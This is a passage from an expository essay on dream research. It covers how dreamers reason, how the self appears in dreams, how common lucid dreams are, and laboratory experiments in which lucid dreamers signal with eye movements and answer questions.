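Kahan and LaBerge (2011), in *Dreaming and waking*, later sampled each person's experience several times, in late-night REM sleep and in waking life. They again found surprisingly similar thinking and sensory experience. But ratings differed markedly on how realistic and logically coherent the experience was, including how typical its events, actions and places were. Dreamers may attend, comment and plan much as waking people do, but in a world that makes less sense. This is a large exception to the case for similarity, and it is close to the kind of difference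 that the sceptic's opponents need.

Kahan and Sullivan's questions help explain how people can score well on reflection without doubting the dream. The woman searching for her passport could truthfully answer yes to the question "Did you think about what was happening around you?" She could also answer yes when asked whether she felt any emotion, focused on a task or had unusual difficulty achieving something. All these answers contribute to a high metacognition score, but none requires her to ask whether the kitchen is real.

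### Thinking within a dream and thinking about it

David Kahn and Hobson separated these two abilities in a 2005 study, whose results Kahn restates in *Reactions to Dream Content* (2019). They collected 178 dream reports over two weeks from 24 young adults and two older men who were experts in dream research. The reports contained 747 instances of thinking. For each event in a dream, participants said whether they would have thought in the same way if it had happened while they were awake, and whether they would have thought the same about it happening at all.

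| Compared with waking | Thinking within the event | Thinking about the event |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 58.7% | 39.2% |
| Different | 32.9% | 55.1% |
| Could not decide | 6.4% | 3.5% |

Kahn presents these figures as percentages of participants, but they are more likely to be averages of each person's answers, because 58.7% of 26 people is not a whole number. People were more than four times as likely to say that only their thinking about the event would have been different as to say that only their thinking within it would have been.

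One participant dreamt of being chased in a race by a man who stopped to make clay sculptures. In the dream she saw a chance to win, but she said that if she had been awake, she would have thought it weird that he had stopped. Her reasoning was sound once she accepted the situation, since a rival who stops is easier to beat, but she didn't question the situation itself. The search for the passport in the kitchen dream follows the same pattern.

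Kahn's later analysis extends this to emotions. Almost all the comments participants wrote about their thinking also mentioned an emotional reaction, and participants generally said they would have reacted the same way if awake. The original study was not designed to ask about emotions, and Kahn says a future study should ask directly. Domhoff (2023) describes emotions as relatively absent from dreams. The two claims are compatible, because emotions could be less common in dreams but still fit the situation when they occur.

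The study's main weakness is that participants had to guess how they would have thought in situations that mostly never happened to them. Waking people may overestimate how critical they would be, particularly once they know the event was a dream. The 39.2% who said their thinking about the event would have been the same may have been as critical in the dream as when awake, or the event may have been too ordinary to question.

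### Why the two groups disagree

Distinguishing between thinking within a dream and thinking about it resolves much of the conflict. Kahan and LaBerge asked mostly about attention, feelings and actions within a situation, and found dreamers similar to waking people in these respects. Those who call dreamers uncritical mean that dreamers don't question the situation itself. Horton (2020), in *Key Concepts in Dream Research*, concludes that dreaming cognition differs from waking cognition in a few ways but is not deficient overall. The main difference is in reality monitoring, the process that sorts what was perceived from what was imagined or remembered. Gross (2021) also suggests that reality monitoring differs between dreaming and waking imagination.

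The two groups also sampled different experiences. In 1996, Kahan and LaBerge asked participants for a dream they remembered well, and in 2011 they sampled late-night REM sleep, when dreams tend to be long and detailed. *Brain-Mind States* compared thought across sleep stages. A person can have fewer thoughts in REM sleep than when awake and still have plenty in the dreams they remember best.

Waking people also seldom question whether their surroundings are real, because ordinary activities such as making breakfast give them no reason to. If researchers count such doubts over an ordinary fifteen minutes, dreamers and waking people may both score close to zero. The difference should appear when something impossible happens, so a better test would measure what share of impossible events people question in each state. Researchers could use virtual reality to present such events to waking people.

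The continuity view explains the missing criticism differently. Domhoff (2010) suggests that an activated brain dreams by default unless outside stimuli or a sense of who and where one is keeps it focused on reality. On this account, waking people may be more critical simply because they are constantly reminded of their situation, not because they reason better about it. But Domhoff also accepts what he calls "cognitive insufficiencies" in dreaming, including a lack of memories of specific past events, which he links to reduced activity in parts of the brain. His position is therefore closer to Hobson's than the labels "continuity" and "difference" suggest, though they disagree about what causes dreams.

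### Bizarreness and the wandering mind

Domhoff found that laboratory dream reports overwhelmingly concern everyday people, places and activities, with relatively little that is bizarre, although strange events were once the standard evidence that dreamers think poorly. In *Bizarreness of Lucid and Non-lucid Dream*, Yu and Shen (2020) had two judges divide dream reports into elements such as people, places, actions and objects, and mark each one as bizarre or not. In non-lucid dreams, about 20% of the elements were bizarre, or nearly three in an average report of around 14 elements. How bizarre dreams appear therefore depends greatly on whether researchers count elements or whole dreams, because most dreams contain something odd even though most of a dream can be ordinary.

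Kirberg attributes the bizarre shifts in both dreams and mind wandering to thoughts moving by association, with little deliberate control over where they go next. If so, bizarreness need not be a sign that reasoning has broken down. This explanation fits the shift from the passport to the school shoes, which resembles how a daydreamer's mind might move from one trip to another, but it does not explain why the dreamer accepts the result.

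Other researchers place focused thought, mind wandering and dreaming on a scale of decreasing deliberate control. Ortega, Gross and Schooler (2025), in *When life is but a dream*, propose extending the idea that waking and dreaming are continuous to cover the content of thoughts, how thinking feels and brain activity. Lawson and Thompson argue that daydreams are closer to dreams than other mind wandering is, because daydreams are more stable, emotional and story-like.

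Waking thought can come even closer to dreaming. In 1973 David Foulkes and a colleague had 16 female students recline in a moderately lit room while recordings confirmed that they were awake. When the researchers asked what had been going through their minds, 24% of the samples were visual and dramatic, and the students had experienced them as dreams. Foulkes and another colleague repeated the study in 1975 with ten men and ten women, whom they interrupted at 12 random moments, and 19% of the samples resembled dreams. In another 20%, people's minds were wandering but they knew they were in the laboratory, and in 22% they were lost in thought and unaware of the laboratory.

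Domhoff and Fox take these results to show that people can dream while awake. Their conclusion requires a definition of dreaming that does not mention sleep. The samples also came from people lying down with little to do. Researchers have since found that parts of a waking person's brain can briefly show sleep-like activity, which the recordings of the 1970s may have missed. Still, the findings make it harder to claim that people lose track of their surroundings only in sleep. They do not show how often people took the imagined scene to be real, or how long they would have continued to without an interruption.

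### How common lucid dreams are

When dreamers question the whole situation and correctly conclude that they are dreaming, they are having a lucid dream. Yu and Shen gave 326 Chinese university students a definition and an example of lucid dreaming, then asked how often they had experienced it. They compared the results with earlier surveys, most of which were also of students.

| Sample | At least one lucid dream |
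|---|---|
| China, earlier survey | 92% |
| Germany | 82% |
| China, Yu and Shen's survey | 81.3% |
| France | 81.1% |
| Israel | 78.6% |
| Brazil | 77.2% |
| Japan | 47% |

Most of the figures are close to 80%. The earlier Chinese survey used only a short question without a clear definition, so some people may have counted dreams that were merely vivid. Yu and Shen suggest that Japanese respondents may be reluctant to discuss strange dreams, but they did not test this. Students who volunteer for dream research may also have more lucid dreams than other people.

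Fewer people have lucid dreams regularly than have ever had one. In Yu and Shen's sample, 30.4% of students had at least one a month and only 1.8% had several a week. On average, the students had about one lucid dream a month and remembered dreams nearly four times a week, or roughly one lucid dream for every 16 times they remembered dreaming. This ratio is approximate because the students estimated their own habits and may remember lucid dreams better than ordinary ones.

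Lucid dreams differ from ordinary ones in more than the knowledge that one is dreaming. In *Measuring Consciousness in Dreams*, Voss (2013) compared lucid dreams with ordinary dreams from REM sleep to develop a scale that measures these differences. Lucid dreamers tend to score higher on insight, control, thought and positive emotion. However, Horton warns researchers against treating control as part of lucidity.

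Yu and Shen compared 67 pairs of dreams, one lucid and one ordinary from each student, and found that bizarre elements made up 15% of the lucid dreams and 20% of the ordinary ones. This gives some reason to question whether people become lucid because they notice something bizarre. The researchers propose that better metacognition leads both to lucidity and to a less bizarre dream. However, the students described their dreams from memory, and someone who becomes lucid may then make the dream more orderly. A single strange event could also prompt the realisation, however ordinary the rest of the dream was. The study does at least show that more strangeness does not reliably make people doubt that they are awake, since they failed to notice they were dreaming in the more bizarre dreams.

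## How the self appears in dreams

How well a dreamer thinks is a separate question from how much of the waking self appears in the dream. The woman in the kitchen, for example, searches sensibly for her passport but is wrong about her own age.

### Location and viewpoint

Most dreamers seem to be in a particular place and see it through their own eyes. *Dream self-concept* (2025) cites research from 1994 in which most dreams were wholly or mostly in the first-person view. *Self-Representation and Perspectives in Dreams* (Rosen and Sutton, 2013) describes a large study in which the dreamer took an active part in 71% of reports, was present but inactive in 11%, and was uninvolved or absent in the other 18%.

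*Observer dreams* reports, citing earlier research, that the dreamer is absent or uninvolved in more than 10% of adult REM dreams. Yet D'Agostino, Castelnovo and Scarone (2013), in *Dreaming and the neurobiology of self*, call dreams without a self exceedingly rare and say that they generally come from slow-wave sleep. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a self. A dreamer who watches a quarrel from a street corner, or from a bodiless point in the air, is uninvolved but still has a viewpoint. *Lucid Dreaming or Dreaming That You're Dreaming?* argues that even a dreamer who is only a viewpoint feels like a subject located somewhere in relation to the scene.

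Some dreamers see themselves from outside. In an Italian collection of 800 laboratory dreams, one person saw their own body, an odd shade of beige, lying on a bed. Another rode after a man who was himself, and also watched the whole chase. Both dreamers took the figure to be themselves, apparently without working it out from its appearance.

Waking people often remember or imagine themselves from outside too, so an outside viewpoint in a dream does not mean that the self has broken down. Rosen and Sutton suggest it may be a sign of flexibility. They also point out that the usual scoring schemes record whether the dreamer took part, not the dreamer's viewpoint, so the percentages above do not show how common outside viewpoints are.

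### The body

Dreamers walk, run and pick things up, so most of them seem to have a body. But they rarely mention touch, heat or pain, as Windt, Harkness and Lenggenhager (2014) note in *Tickle me, I think I might be dreaming!* The dream body can also differ from the real one. For example, one of their participants dreamed of having a toe that looked like a banana.

Dreamers may have such sensations but not think them worth mentioning, as with passing doubts, so a fair comparison would need waking reports collected in the same way.

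Some dreamers explicitly say they had no body. One person in the Italian research dreamt of being inside a giant photocopier as a mind without a body, and so could not see themselves.

A sensation from the sleeper's own body can also appear in a dream as someone else's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when researchers inflated a blood-pressure cuff on sleepers' legs, the pressure sometimes led to dreams of wearing strange shoes. In another case, the dreamer saw a vehicle accidentally run over somebody else's leg. If the pressure prompted this scene, it affected the dream without seeming to come from the dreamer's own body.

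### Acting and choosing

D'Agostino and colleagues describe deliberate action in ordinary dreams as absent or strongly diminished, and say that dreamers mostly act automatically. This is their summary, not a measurement, but if it is right, the 71% of reports with an active dreamer do not necessarily show that agency survives sleep. Kahan and LaBerge's students reported making some choices in dreams, though fewer than in waking life.

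Both descriptions can be true of the same dream. The woman in the kitchen is actively searching, but she may never have decided to search or considered giving up. Waking people also do many things without deciding to, such as driving home by a familiar route, but they can usually stop and reconsider. That ability seems to be the weakest part of an ordinary dreamer's agency.

### Memory of one's own life

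According to Rosen and Sutton, dreamers cannot reliably recall their waking lives, and waking people cannot clearly recall their dreams. Some waking memory does remain in dreams, since the dreamer in the kitchen still knew her grandmother. The philosopher James argues that dreaming of a particular person is at least partly a matter of remembering them.

Recalling a particular past event may be harder. Gregory doubts that ordinary dreamers can do his proposed test of picturing a forest, because they would have to make fairly rational judgements about the past. His doubt fits Domhoff's observation that dreams lack memories of specific events. A dreamer could therefore know that someone is her grandmother without being able to recall the last time they met.

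Lucid dreamers remember more, though still imperfectly. In *Lucid dream mathematics*, Stumbrys, Erlacher and Schmidt (2011) asked experienced lucid dreamers to put two sums to characters in their dreams. The dreamers asked both in only 10 of 18 reports, and three times they used the wrong kind of sum. Uncooperative characters may explain some of these failures, but people who know they are dreaming do not always carry out a plan they made while awake.

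### Revonsuo, Metzinger and Windt

Philosophers and scientists disagree about the dream self as a whole. Antti Revonsuo, who regards dreaming as the clearest natural example of consciousness at work, holds that people experience themselves in dreams, including their bodies, as they do when awake. In his view, the self is typically at the centre of a world in dreams, as it is in waking experience, though he accepts that a few dreams contain no self.

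Metzinger argues that ordinary dreams lack important layers of the waking self: memory of one's life, agency, a stable first-person perspective, insight into one's own mental state and self-knowledge. Windt holds that bodily experience is more variable and typically weaker in dreams than in waking life. In her view, the minimal self needs only a sense of being located in space and time, not a sense of owning a body.

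Revonsuo is most convincing about location, because most dreamers find themselves in the middle of a scene. He is less convincing about the body, given the examples of the photocopier and the misplaced leg. Metzinger's case is strongest for memory and self-knowledge. It is weaker for agency, which seems reduced but not missing. It is also weaker for a stable perspective, if that means where the dreamer sees from, since in most dreams people see through their own eyes.

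Windt needs less evidence than the other two, because a single genuine dream of being located without a body would show that people can feel they are somewhere without feeling they have a body. The photocopier dream looks like one, although the dreamer may have decided only afterwards that they had been "a mind". Her claim that bodily experience is typically weaker in dreams depends on how often dreamers feel their bodies, and the available reports are a poor guide to that.

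### Mirrors and one's own face

To recognise themselves in a mirror, a person has to take the reflection to be themselves, and the reflection has to look like them. Dreams could separate these two requirements, since the dreamers who saw their own bodies from outside knew the bodies were theirs without checking their features.

The evidence about mirrors in dreams is very thin. Rosen and Sutton quote a report that Revonsuo collected from a blond 25-year-old woman. She dreamt that she was a dark-haired, strongly built Finnish soldier in the Second World War. Later in the dream she looked in a mirror and saw a blond, strongly built woman.

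She called the reflection "myself", and it had her real sex and hair colour but the soldier's build. She did not mention a face, or make clear whether the change surprised her or whether she changed before she looked or because she looked. Her dream shows that a dreamer can accept a reflection that only partly resembles her, but a single dream is not enough to establish how often dreamers recognise themselves.

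*Perceiving Facial Features* (2025) reports that some people say they cannot see the facial features of the characters in their dreams. If they cannot see their own features either, they may guess when asked whether the face in the mirror was theirs. Researchers would do better to ask what the dreamer saw before asking who they thought it was.

### Dreams of being someone else

The soldier dream also belongs to a rarer group, which Rosen and Sutton call *vicarious dreams*, in which the dreamer sees through the eyes of somebody else. Rosen has dreamt of being a male engineer trying to stop a spaceship from crashing into the earth, and of being an old man having a heart attack. When dreamers see themselves from outside, by contrast, the figure they see is still the dreamer.

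When someone dreams of being Napoleon and thinks, "I see the battle," it is unclear who "I" refers to. The real Napoleon is dead, so he is not the one having this thought. The sleeper seems a better candidate, but may not appear in the dream at all.

David Velleman solved a similar puzzle about imagination by proposing that someone who imagines being Napoleon deliberately frames their thoughts from Napoleon's point of view while keeping their own. Rosen and Sutton argue that this does not work for ordinary dreams, because the dreamer has only one point of view and does not know that it is a pretence. They accept that a dreamer could sometimes frame the thoughts and later forget doing so, but doubt that this explains every case. They also reject unconscious framing, because Velleman's account requires the imaginer to know whose thoughts they are framing.

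They leave three possibilities open. The protagonist may be the dreamer in an altered form, though they do not think this covers every case. There may be a separate self that exists only during the dream, or during part of it. Or there may be no self, only a point of view that nobody occupies.

It is hard to tell from a report whether the dreamer was an altered version of herself or someone else. The student said "I am" a soldier, but she would say that in either case. Rosen and Sutton concede that she may have been an altered version of herself. They regard the waking self's absence from a dream as a mark of the vicarious kind, but ordinary dreamers also lack much of their waking identity, and a dreamer can forget her name and age without becoming another person.

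A clearer case of a second self would need positive evidence, such as a different name, past and set of worries that persisted through the dream. Even that might not be enough. Awake people can become absorbed in a fantasy and, as Rosen and Sutton acknowledge, briefly lose the double point of view that Velleman describes. Few would say that a new person existed during the fantasy. The simplest explanation for most of these dreams therefore seems to be that the dreamer is altered, though this does not settle what "I" refers to during the dream.

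### Whether the dreamer and the dream self are one individual

The philosopher J. J. Valberg argues that in all dreams, not just vicarious ones, the subject of the dream, who is at the centre of its events, is distinct from the sleeper who later remembers it. A dream has its own space and time, so nobody could walk from the kitchen in the dream to the bedroom where the sleeper is lying. Valberg therefore thinks it makes no sense to say that one individual crosses from the dream world to the waking world when the sleeper wakes.

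If he is right, Descartes' claim that *he* was the one deceived in his dreams has no simple interpretation. Augustine had earlier used a similar distinction to argue that people are not responsible for what they do in dreams.

Valberg's best example is a dream in which he is a person called X and meets JV, the man he is in waking life. X can feel pain and think "I am in pain" while looking at JV from outside, so X and JV are two characters in the dream. The kitchen dream has no such pair. Its events take place in a separate space, but that does not show that the experience does too. The experience of searching the kitchen occurred in a particular brain on a particular night, even though the kitchen itself has no location in the real world. Lucid dreamers who give the agreed eye signals also carry an intention from waking life into the dream, across the gap Valberg sees between the two.

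Memory also links the dreaming self to the waking one. Locke imagined two men who shared one soul, which thought continuously and was in each man while the other slept. He held that if one man remembered nothing of what the soul thought in the other, they were two persons. People do remember some of their dreams, so by this standard the woman who remembers searching the kitchen in her dream is the same person who searched it. Forgotten dreams are harder to connect to the waking self. Revonsuo suggests that a dream comes to feel like one's own only when one remembers it after waking. On this view, forgotten dreams would be experiences that occurred in a person's brain but never became theirs.

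A dream experience plausibly belongs to the sleeper whether or not they remember it, and memory affects only whether they know about it. Otherwise, an alarm clock could change who had been frightened an hour earlier by waking the sleeper in time to remember the dream, which would be odd. On this view, Valberg's argument shows that a character in a dream need not be the sleeper, but not that someone else had the dream.

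### Tickling oneself in a dream

Recognising one's own acts is easier to test than recognising one's identity. Most people can hardly tickle themselves, and a common explanation is that the brain predicts the feeling its own movements will produce and dampens it. A tickle from someone else is harder to predict and so feels stronger. In a 1971 experiment with a tickling device, the tickle felt weakest when people moved the device themselves, stronger when someone else moved their hand, and strongest when another person did the tickling.

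Sleep may disturb this mechanism. In 2006, Mark Blagrove and colleagues found that people who had just woken from REM dreams could tickle themselves, and suggested that the dreaming brain confuses its own stimulation with stimulation from outside. To study ticklishness during the dream itself, Windt and colleagues recruited visitors to a German website for lucid dreamers. They asked participants to tickle their own foot with a feather, brush or similar tool, and then to have someone else do it. Participants were to do both while awake, in imagination and in a lucid dream. Sixty-one people began, nine submitted a dream report and seven completed the task. The table gives their average ratings of ticklishness, from 0 to 10.

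| State | Tickled by another | Tickling oneself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 8.3 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Imagining | 6.3 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Lucid dream | 5.6 | 4.6 | 1.0 |

A tickle from a dream character felt much like self-tickling does in waking life. The researchers had expected self-tickling in a dream to feel like a tickle from another person. They suggest that the process that weakens the feeling of self-tickling also weakens tickles from characters the dreamer controls. One participant's dream fits this idea, because an unexpected tickle from a character felt stronger than one the dreamer had willed.

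Self-tickling felt no weaker in the dream than awake, which suggests that touch is not simply faint in dreams. But seven people are too few to establish either result, and the lack of a statistically significant difference between self-tickling and tickling by others in the dream is weak evidence that there was none. The researchers made twelve comparisons between the two kinds of tickling without correcting for multiple comparisons. They also could not check when people were asleep, and some reports were too short to confirm lucidity. A few dream characters refused to help or poked the dreamer instead.

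The dreamers' comments about the characters may be more informative than the ratings. They knew they were producing the characters and sometimes controlled them, but still experienced them as other people. In waking experiments, by contrast, controlling a false hand can make it feel like one's own. Windt and colleagues propose that the brain assumes there is exactly one self at any moment, even when it is producing several bodies. This could explain why the grandmother in the kitchen seems to be someone else. But lucid dreamers have more control than ordinary dreamers, so their experience may not apply to an ordinary dream like that one.

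### Setting sums for dream characters

Adult dreams contain an average of two to four characters besides the dreamer, and these characters often seem to have minds of their own. In 1989 the psychologist Paul Tholey had nine lucid dreamers set tasks for their dream characters. The characters could draw, rhyme and produce words that the dreamers did not know, but they did badly at arithmetic.

Stumbrys and colleagues looked at the arithmetic more closely. Their twelve participants, nine men and three women, slept at home and sent in 18 reports, which contained 47 attempts at sums. Most were as easy as 3 + 4 or 15 ÷ 3. Dream characters gave 13 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. Another five were partly right, usually because a character corrected a first mistake, and nine attempts produced no valid answer. Two characters ran away when the dreamer asked them for an answer, and one of them cried.

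Dream characters did better at multiplication and division, with 11 right and 7 wrong, than at addition and subtraction, with 2 right and 12 wrong. But different people set the two kinds of problem, so the difference may come from the dreamers rather than the type of problem. The dreamers also made mistakes. One thought 15 ÷ 3 was 3 when the brother in his dream correctly answered 5.

The dreamer knew how to divide 15 by 3, so the dreamer's own brain could have supplied the brother's answer without the dreamer being aware of it, much as a forgotten name comes to someone who has stopped trying to remember it. The answer therefore doesn't show that the brother had a separate mind. Characters were right in 8 of 18 cases when the dreamer knew the answer by heart and in 2 of 9 when the dreamer did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

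The characters' mistakes in arithmetic also don't show that they lacked consciousness, because conscious people get sums wrong. Tholey's dreamers asked characters directly whether they were conscious. One replied that it certainly was, but that it doubted the dreamer was, given such stupid questions. Tholey concluded that people should take dream characters as seriously as if they were conscious. But a novelist can write the same reply for a character who feels nothing, and a sleeping brain that can produce a grandmother's voice can presumably produce a witty reply. A character's behaviour would be evidence of a second consciousness only if the dreamer's brain could not produce it without one, and neither conversation nor arithmetic meets that standard.

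## Experiments carried out inside lucid dreams

The lucid dreamers who gave their dream characters sums to solve slept at home, so researchers had only the dreamers' own reports that they were asleep. In a laboratory, a lucid dreamer can mark a moment in the dream with a signal that appears on the sleep recording. Researchers can then time what the dreamer does, ask questions during the dream and compare the answers with what the dreamer says after waking.

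### How a dreamer signals

REM sleep paralyses most of the muscles a person could use to communicate, but it spares the ones that move the eyes, as *The new science of sleep* explains. SleepTower's *Lucid Dreaming*, a reference website, credits Keith Hearne (1975) and Stephen LaBerge (1980) with seeing how to use this. LaBerge and three colleagues published their verification of lucid dreaming in 1981. The method has changed little since:

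1. Before sleep, the experimenter teaches the person a pattern, usually left-right-left-right. The person practises looking all the way to each side, as if at their own ears, without moving their head.
2. The person goes to sleep wearing the usual electrodes.
3. On realising that they are dreaming, they look left and right in the dream. Their real eyes make the same movements, which are larger and more regular than most eye movements in REM sleep.
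4. If there is a task, they give the signal again when they start and when they finish.
5. After waking, they say whether they were lucid and what they did.

Researchers call a dream a signal-verified lucid dream only if the dreamer's report matches the signal and the recording shows that the dreamer was asleep when they gave it.

This last condition matters because a person could wake for a moment, move their eyes and doze off again. To rule that out, researchers check that the chin muscles stayed slack and that the 8–12 Hz waves of relaxed waking did not appear. LaBerge, Baird and Zimbardo (2018), in *Smooth tracking of visual targets distinguishes lucid REM sleep dreaming*, also tested a spinal reflex that weakens in REM sleep and found that it stayed weak while people signalled. One participant signalled, did a ten-second task, signalled again and explored the dream for about another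 minute before waking.

Erlacher, Schädlich and colleagues (2014), in *Time for actions in lucid dreams*, added a separate signal for being awake, which used twice as many eye movements. On two occasions a dreamer had a false awakening, and the experimenters had to wake them. These dreamers had known they were dreaming and carried out a task, but then mistook a dream for waking life. Within a single stretch of REM sleep, dreamers can evidently lose the awareness that they are dreaming.

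Not everyone accepts that signallers are fully asleep. *The Persistent Paradox of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep (REMS)* holds that signalling almost always comes with arousal, and that lucidity with signalling may be a conscious form of waking up. The best evidence against this is the independent scoring in *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* (Konkoly, Appel and colleagues, 2021). Three sleep experts scored the recordings without knowing when anyone had tried to communicate. All three scored REM sleep for 127 of the 158 attempts analysed, but some of this agreement was built in, because the researchers had kept only attempts that at least two experts scored as REM sleep. The researchers also acknowledge that parts of the brain might be awake while others are in REM sleep. By the standard criteria these people were asleep, but the criteria may be too coarse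 to detect a mixture.

### Why dreams are not made up on waking

In 1896 the French logician Edmond Goblot generalised Maury's idea about his guillotine dream, proposing that the dreams we remember occur as we wake up. Eye signals made during lucid dreams are evidence against this, especially when they mark a series of events. A participant in a study by Erlacher and colleagues described playing with some children in a basement, realising he was dreaming, and then counting to 10, to 20 and to 30, with eye signals between the counts. The recording showed all five signals he described, made before he woke.

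A defender of Dennett's cassette theory could say that the sleeper gave the signals without experiencing anything and acquired the memory afterwards. That would mean an unconscious sleeper followed instructions, kept count and, in later studies, answered new questions. One could raise the same doubt about a waking person who counts to 30 and later remembers doing so.

The evidence for ordinary dreams is less direct. In the 1950s William Dement and Nathaniel Kleitman woke people either five or fifteen minutes into REM sleep and asked whether they had been dreaming for five minutes or fifteen. People chose correctly 92 times out of 111, or 83%. This suggests that ordinary dreams also unfold during REM sleep, though people may have judged the time from how much they could remember.

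### How long dreamed actions take

In a pilot study, LaBerge found that counting to ten took about as long in a lucid dream as awake. Daniel Erlacher and Michael Schredl later found the same for counting, but squats took about 40% longer in the dream. Squats involve the body, and in that study they also took longer to do than the counting, so either difference could have been responsible.

Erlacher and colleagues therefore varied the tasks. Five people counted to 10, 20 and 30, eight walked 10, 20 and 30 steps, and eight did a short gymnastics routine of jumps, a forward roll and a half turn, designed to take as long as ten steps. Everyone did their task both awake and in a lucid dream. All three tasks took longer in the dream, but the difference was statistically significant only for walking and gymnastics. With only five people counting, the study could easily have missed a small slowing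 in that task.

The dreamers kept the relative lengths of the counts more accurately than the speed. Counting to 10, 20 and 30 at a steady pace should take up a sixth, a third and a half of the total time, and the dreamers' averages were within about two percentage points of those shares. Dreaming slowed the more complex gymnastics routine no more than it slowed walking. The researchers suggest that dreamed movement may be slow because the muscles send no feedback, or because the brain works more slowly in REM sleep.

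The researchers applied strict criteria and rejected 16 of the 37 lucid dreams they recorded. In one rejected dream, a gymnast felt the forward roll go on almost forever, and the routine took 14.8 seconds instead of 5.6. In another, the dreamer ran instead of walking. The published averages therefore describe dreams in which the task went roughly to plan, and they may not apply to dreams in which time feels strange.

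### Following a moving thumb

Eye movements can also help show whether dream scenes are more like perception or imagination. People's eyes glide smoothly when they watch something move slowly, but usually move in small jumps when they close their eyes and imagine the same movement.

LaBerge, Baird and Zimbardo asked seven people who had several lucid dreams a week to hold out a thumb and follow the nail with their eyes as it moved slowly in a circle or along a line. Six managed the task, which they did awake with their eyes open, awake while imagining it with their eyes closed, and in lucid dreams, where they completed 27 trials. The smoothness of their eye movements did not differ significantly between dreams and waking perception, but their eyes jumped much more often when they imagined the movement. A statistical model based on the jumps and the share of time spent gliding distinguished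 dreamed from imagined tracking with over 98% accuracy.

One woman also *imagined* the movement during a lucid dream, and her eyes jumped as they would if she had imagined it while awake. For her, at least, picturing something in a dream differed from seeing it there. This counts against the view that dream scenes are made of the same kind of images that people form at will. It is also relevant to Gregory's proposed test for being awake, which relies on the assumption that a dream scene and a deliberate image would compete.

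The comparison may not be entirely fair, because the dreamers felt that they were moving an arm, while people who were imagining only pictured the movement, and intending to move may help the eyes move smoothly. Smooth eye movements show only one similarity between dreaming and perception, and the two could still differ in vividness or detail.

### Asking questions during a dream

A dreamer who signals at set points is following a plan made while awake. Answering a new question is harder, because the dreamer has to take in information during the dream. Researchers had made some limited progress towards this before 2021. Peters's *Two-way communication in lucid dreaming using Electrical Muscle Stimulation (EMS)* describes work in which six participants distinguished higher tones from lower ones and replied with their eyes.

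Konkoly and colleagues tested whether 36 people could answer questions while dreaming, in four laboratories in the United States, Germany, France and the Netherlands. The American participants, most with little training, answered spoken sums by moving their eyes left and right a matching number of times. The Germans, all experienced lucid dreamers, learned to read sums in Morse code from flashing lights or beeps. A French man with narcolepsy, a disorder that brings on REM sleep quickly and often goes with frequent lucid dreams, answered yes-or-no questions by tensing the muscles used for smiling or frowning.

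A 19-year-old American who had previously had only two lucid dreams signalled during a nap that he was lucid. An experimenter asked him to subtract 6 from 8. He answered 2 within three seconds, and did so again when the question was repeated. He may have been in sleep paralysis, in which a person feels awake but cannot move, or in a mixture of sleep paralysis and lucid dreaming. The researchers think he was asleep, partly because he did not respond to the next two problems.

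Participants signalled lucidity in 26% of the 57 sessions. The table compares the 158 attempts to communicate during signal-verified lucid dreams with 379 attempts during REM sleep with no sign of lucidity, either at the time or in the later report.

| Response | Lucid dreams | No sign of lucidity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18.4% | 0.3% |
| Wrong | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| Unclear | 17.7% | 2.9% |
| None | 60.1% | 96.6% |

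(The published percentages for lucid dreams add up to 99.4%.)

Most questions went unanswered, so researchers cannot start such a conversation whenever they like. The dreamer may not have heard the question, or may have lost lucidity or begun to wake, so a missing answer is not necessarily a failure of thought. When dreamers gave a clear answer, it was right 29 times and wrong 5 times. Random replies to the sums would have been wrong at least three times as often as right. Some of the unclear responses may also have been correct, because the raters were new to this kind of signal and the researchers counted only judgements made with high confidence.

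However, all 29 correct answers came from six people. The results show that some people can answer questions while dreaming, but give little idea of how many can.

The dreamers sometimes heard the questions as coming from outside the dream and sometimes through something in it, such as a radio. Their memories afterwards were not always accurate. A German participant who correctly answered 4 to "4 minus 0" later said that the question had been "4 plus 0". The researchers could check his account against the recording, which is rarely possible with a dream report.

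### Closing one's eyes in a dream

Dreamers can also report changes in the scene as they happen. In *Using Real-time Reporting to Investigate Visual Experiences in Dreams*, Konkoly, Al-Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked lucid dreamers to open and close their eyes in the dream and report whether they could see anything. Because eye signals might disturb the experience being studied, most dreamers signalled by sniffing, which a tube under the nose recorded. In the final version for healthy participants, one sniff meant open eyes, two meant closed eyes, three meant that nothing was visible and four meant that something was. People with narcolepsy used sniffs to report whether their dream eyes were open or closed, and facial twitches to report whether they could see anything.

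The researchers recruited 13 people, four of them with narcolepsy. Eleven managed to signal, for a total of 150 signals. On 25 occasions, a dreamer closed their eyes and reported within 30 seconds on what they could see. In 13 of these (52%), the dreamer still saw something. One said it was a bright day and everything stayed clear. Another saw a supermarket before closing their eyes and a person pushing a trolley afterwards.

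That figure of about half combines two groups with very different results. Healthy dreamers still saw a scene in only 2 of 8 cases, while participants with narcolepsy did in 11 of 17. All 11 of those cases came from one person, the only participant with narcolepsy who ever signalled that something was visible. The study shows that a dream scene can stay visible after the dreamer closes their eyes, but not how often this happens in people generally.

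Expectation may explain part of the difference. Healthy people expect the world to go dark when they close their eyes. People with narcolepsy often see dream-like images soon after closing their eyes, so they may be less likely to expect darkness. One dreamer with narcolepsy wondered how they could be sure they were closing their eyes, and noticed only a faint feeling of touch, which soon faded. Brain recordings also didn't show the change that normally occurs when waking people close their eyes.

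A waking person who closes their eyes in a lit room almost always stops seeing it, because the scene depends on light reaching the eyes. A dreamed scene doesn't depend on that light, so it can remain when the dreamer closes their eyes within the dream. Still seeing the scene would therefore be strong evidence of dreaming, but losing it would be only weak evidence of being awake, since healthy dreamers lost it in six of eight cases. If those few cases were typical, losing the scene would multiply the odds of being awake by only about 1.3.

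### What these dreamers could keep in mind

The experiments show that sleep does not rule out sustained thought. Some dreamers remembered instructions from the evening before, carried them out in order and kept count. Some held a sum in mind long enough to solve it and then translated the answer into an agreed code. They also remembered that an experimenter in a laboratory was waiting for the signal. An earlier study of brain responses to spoken equations concluded that sleepers lose the ability to calculate. That conclusion now seems too broad, at least for lucid dreamers.

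Most of these tasks lasted seconds, with the longest counts taking about a minute, and the experimenter chose the goal. Forming a plan in the dream and following it may be harder. In *Volitional components of consciousness vary across wakefulness, dreaming and lucid dreaming*, Dresler, Eibl and colleagues (2014) asked ten frequent lucid dreamers to rate their control over their thoughts and actions in each state from 1 to 4.

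| Ability | Awake | Lucid dream | Ordinary dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting as one wishes | 3.10 | 3.33 | 2.21 |
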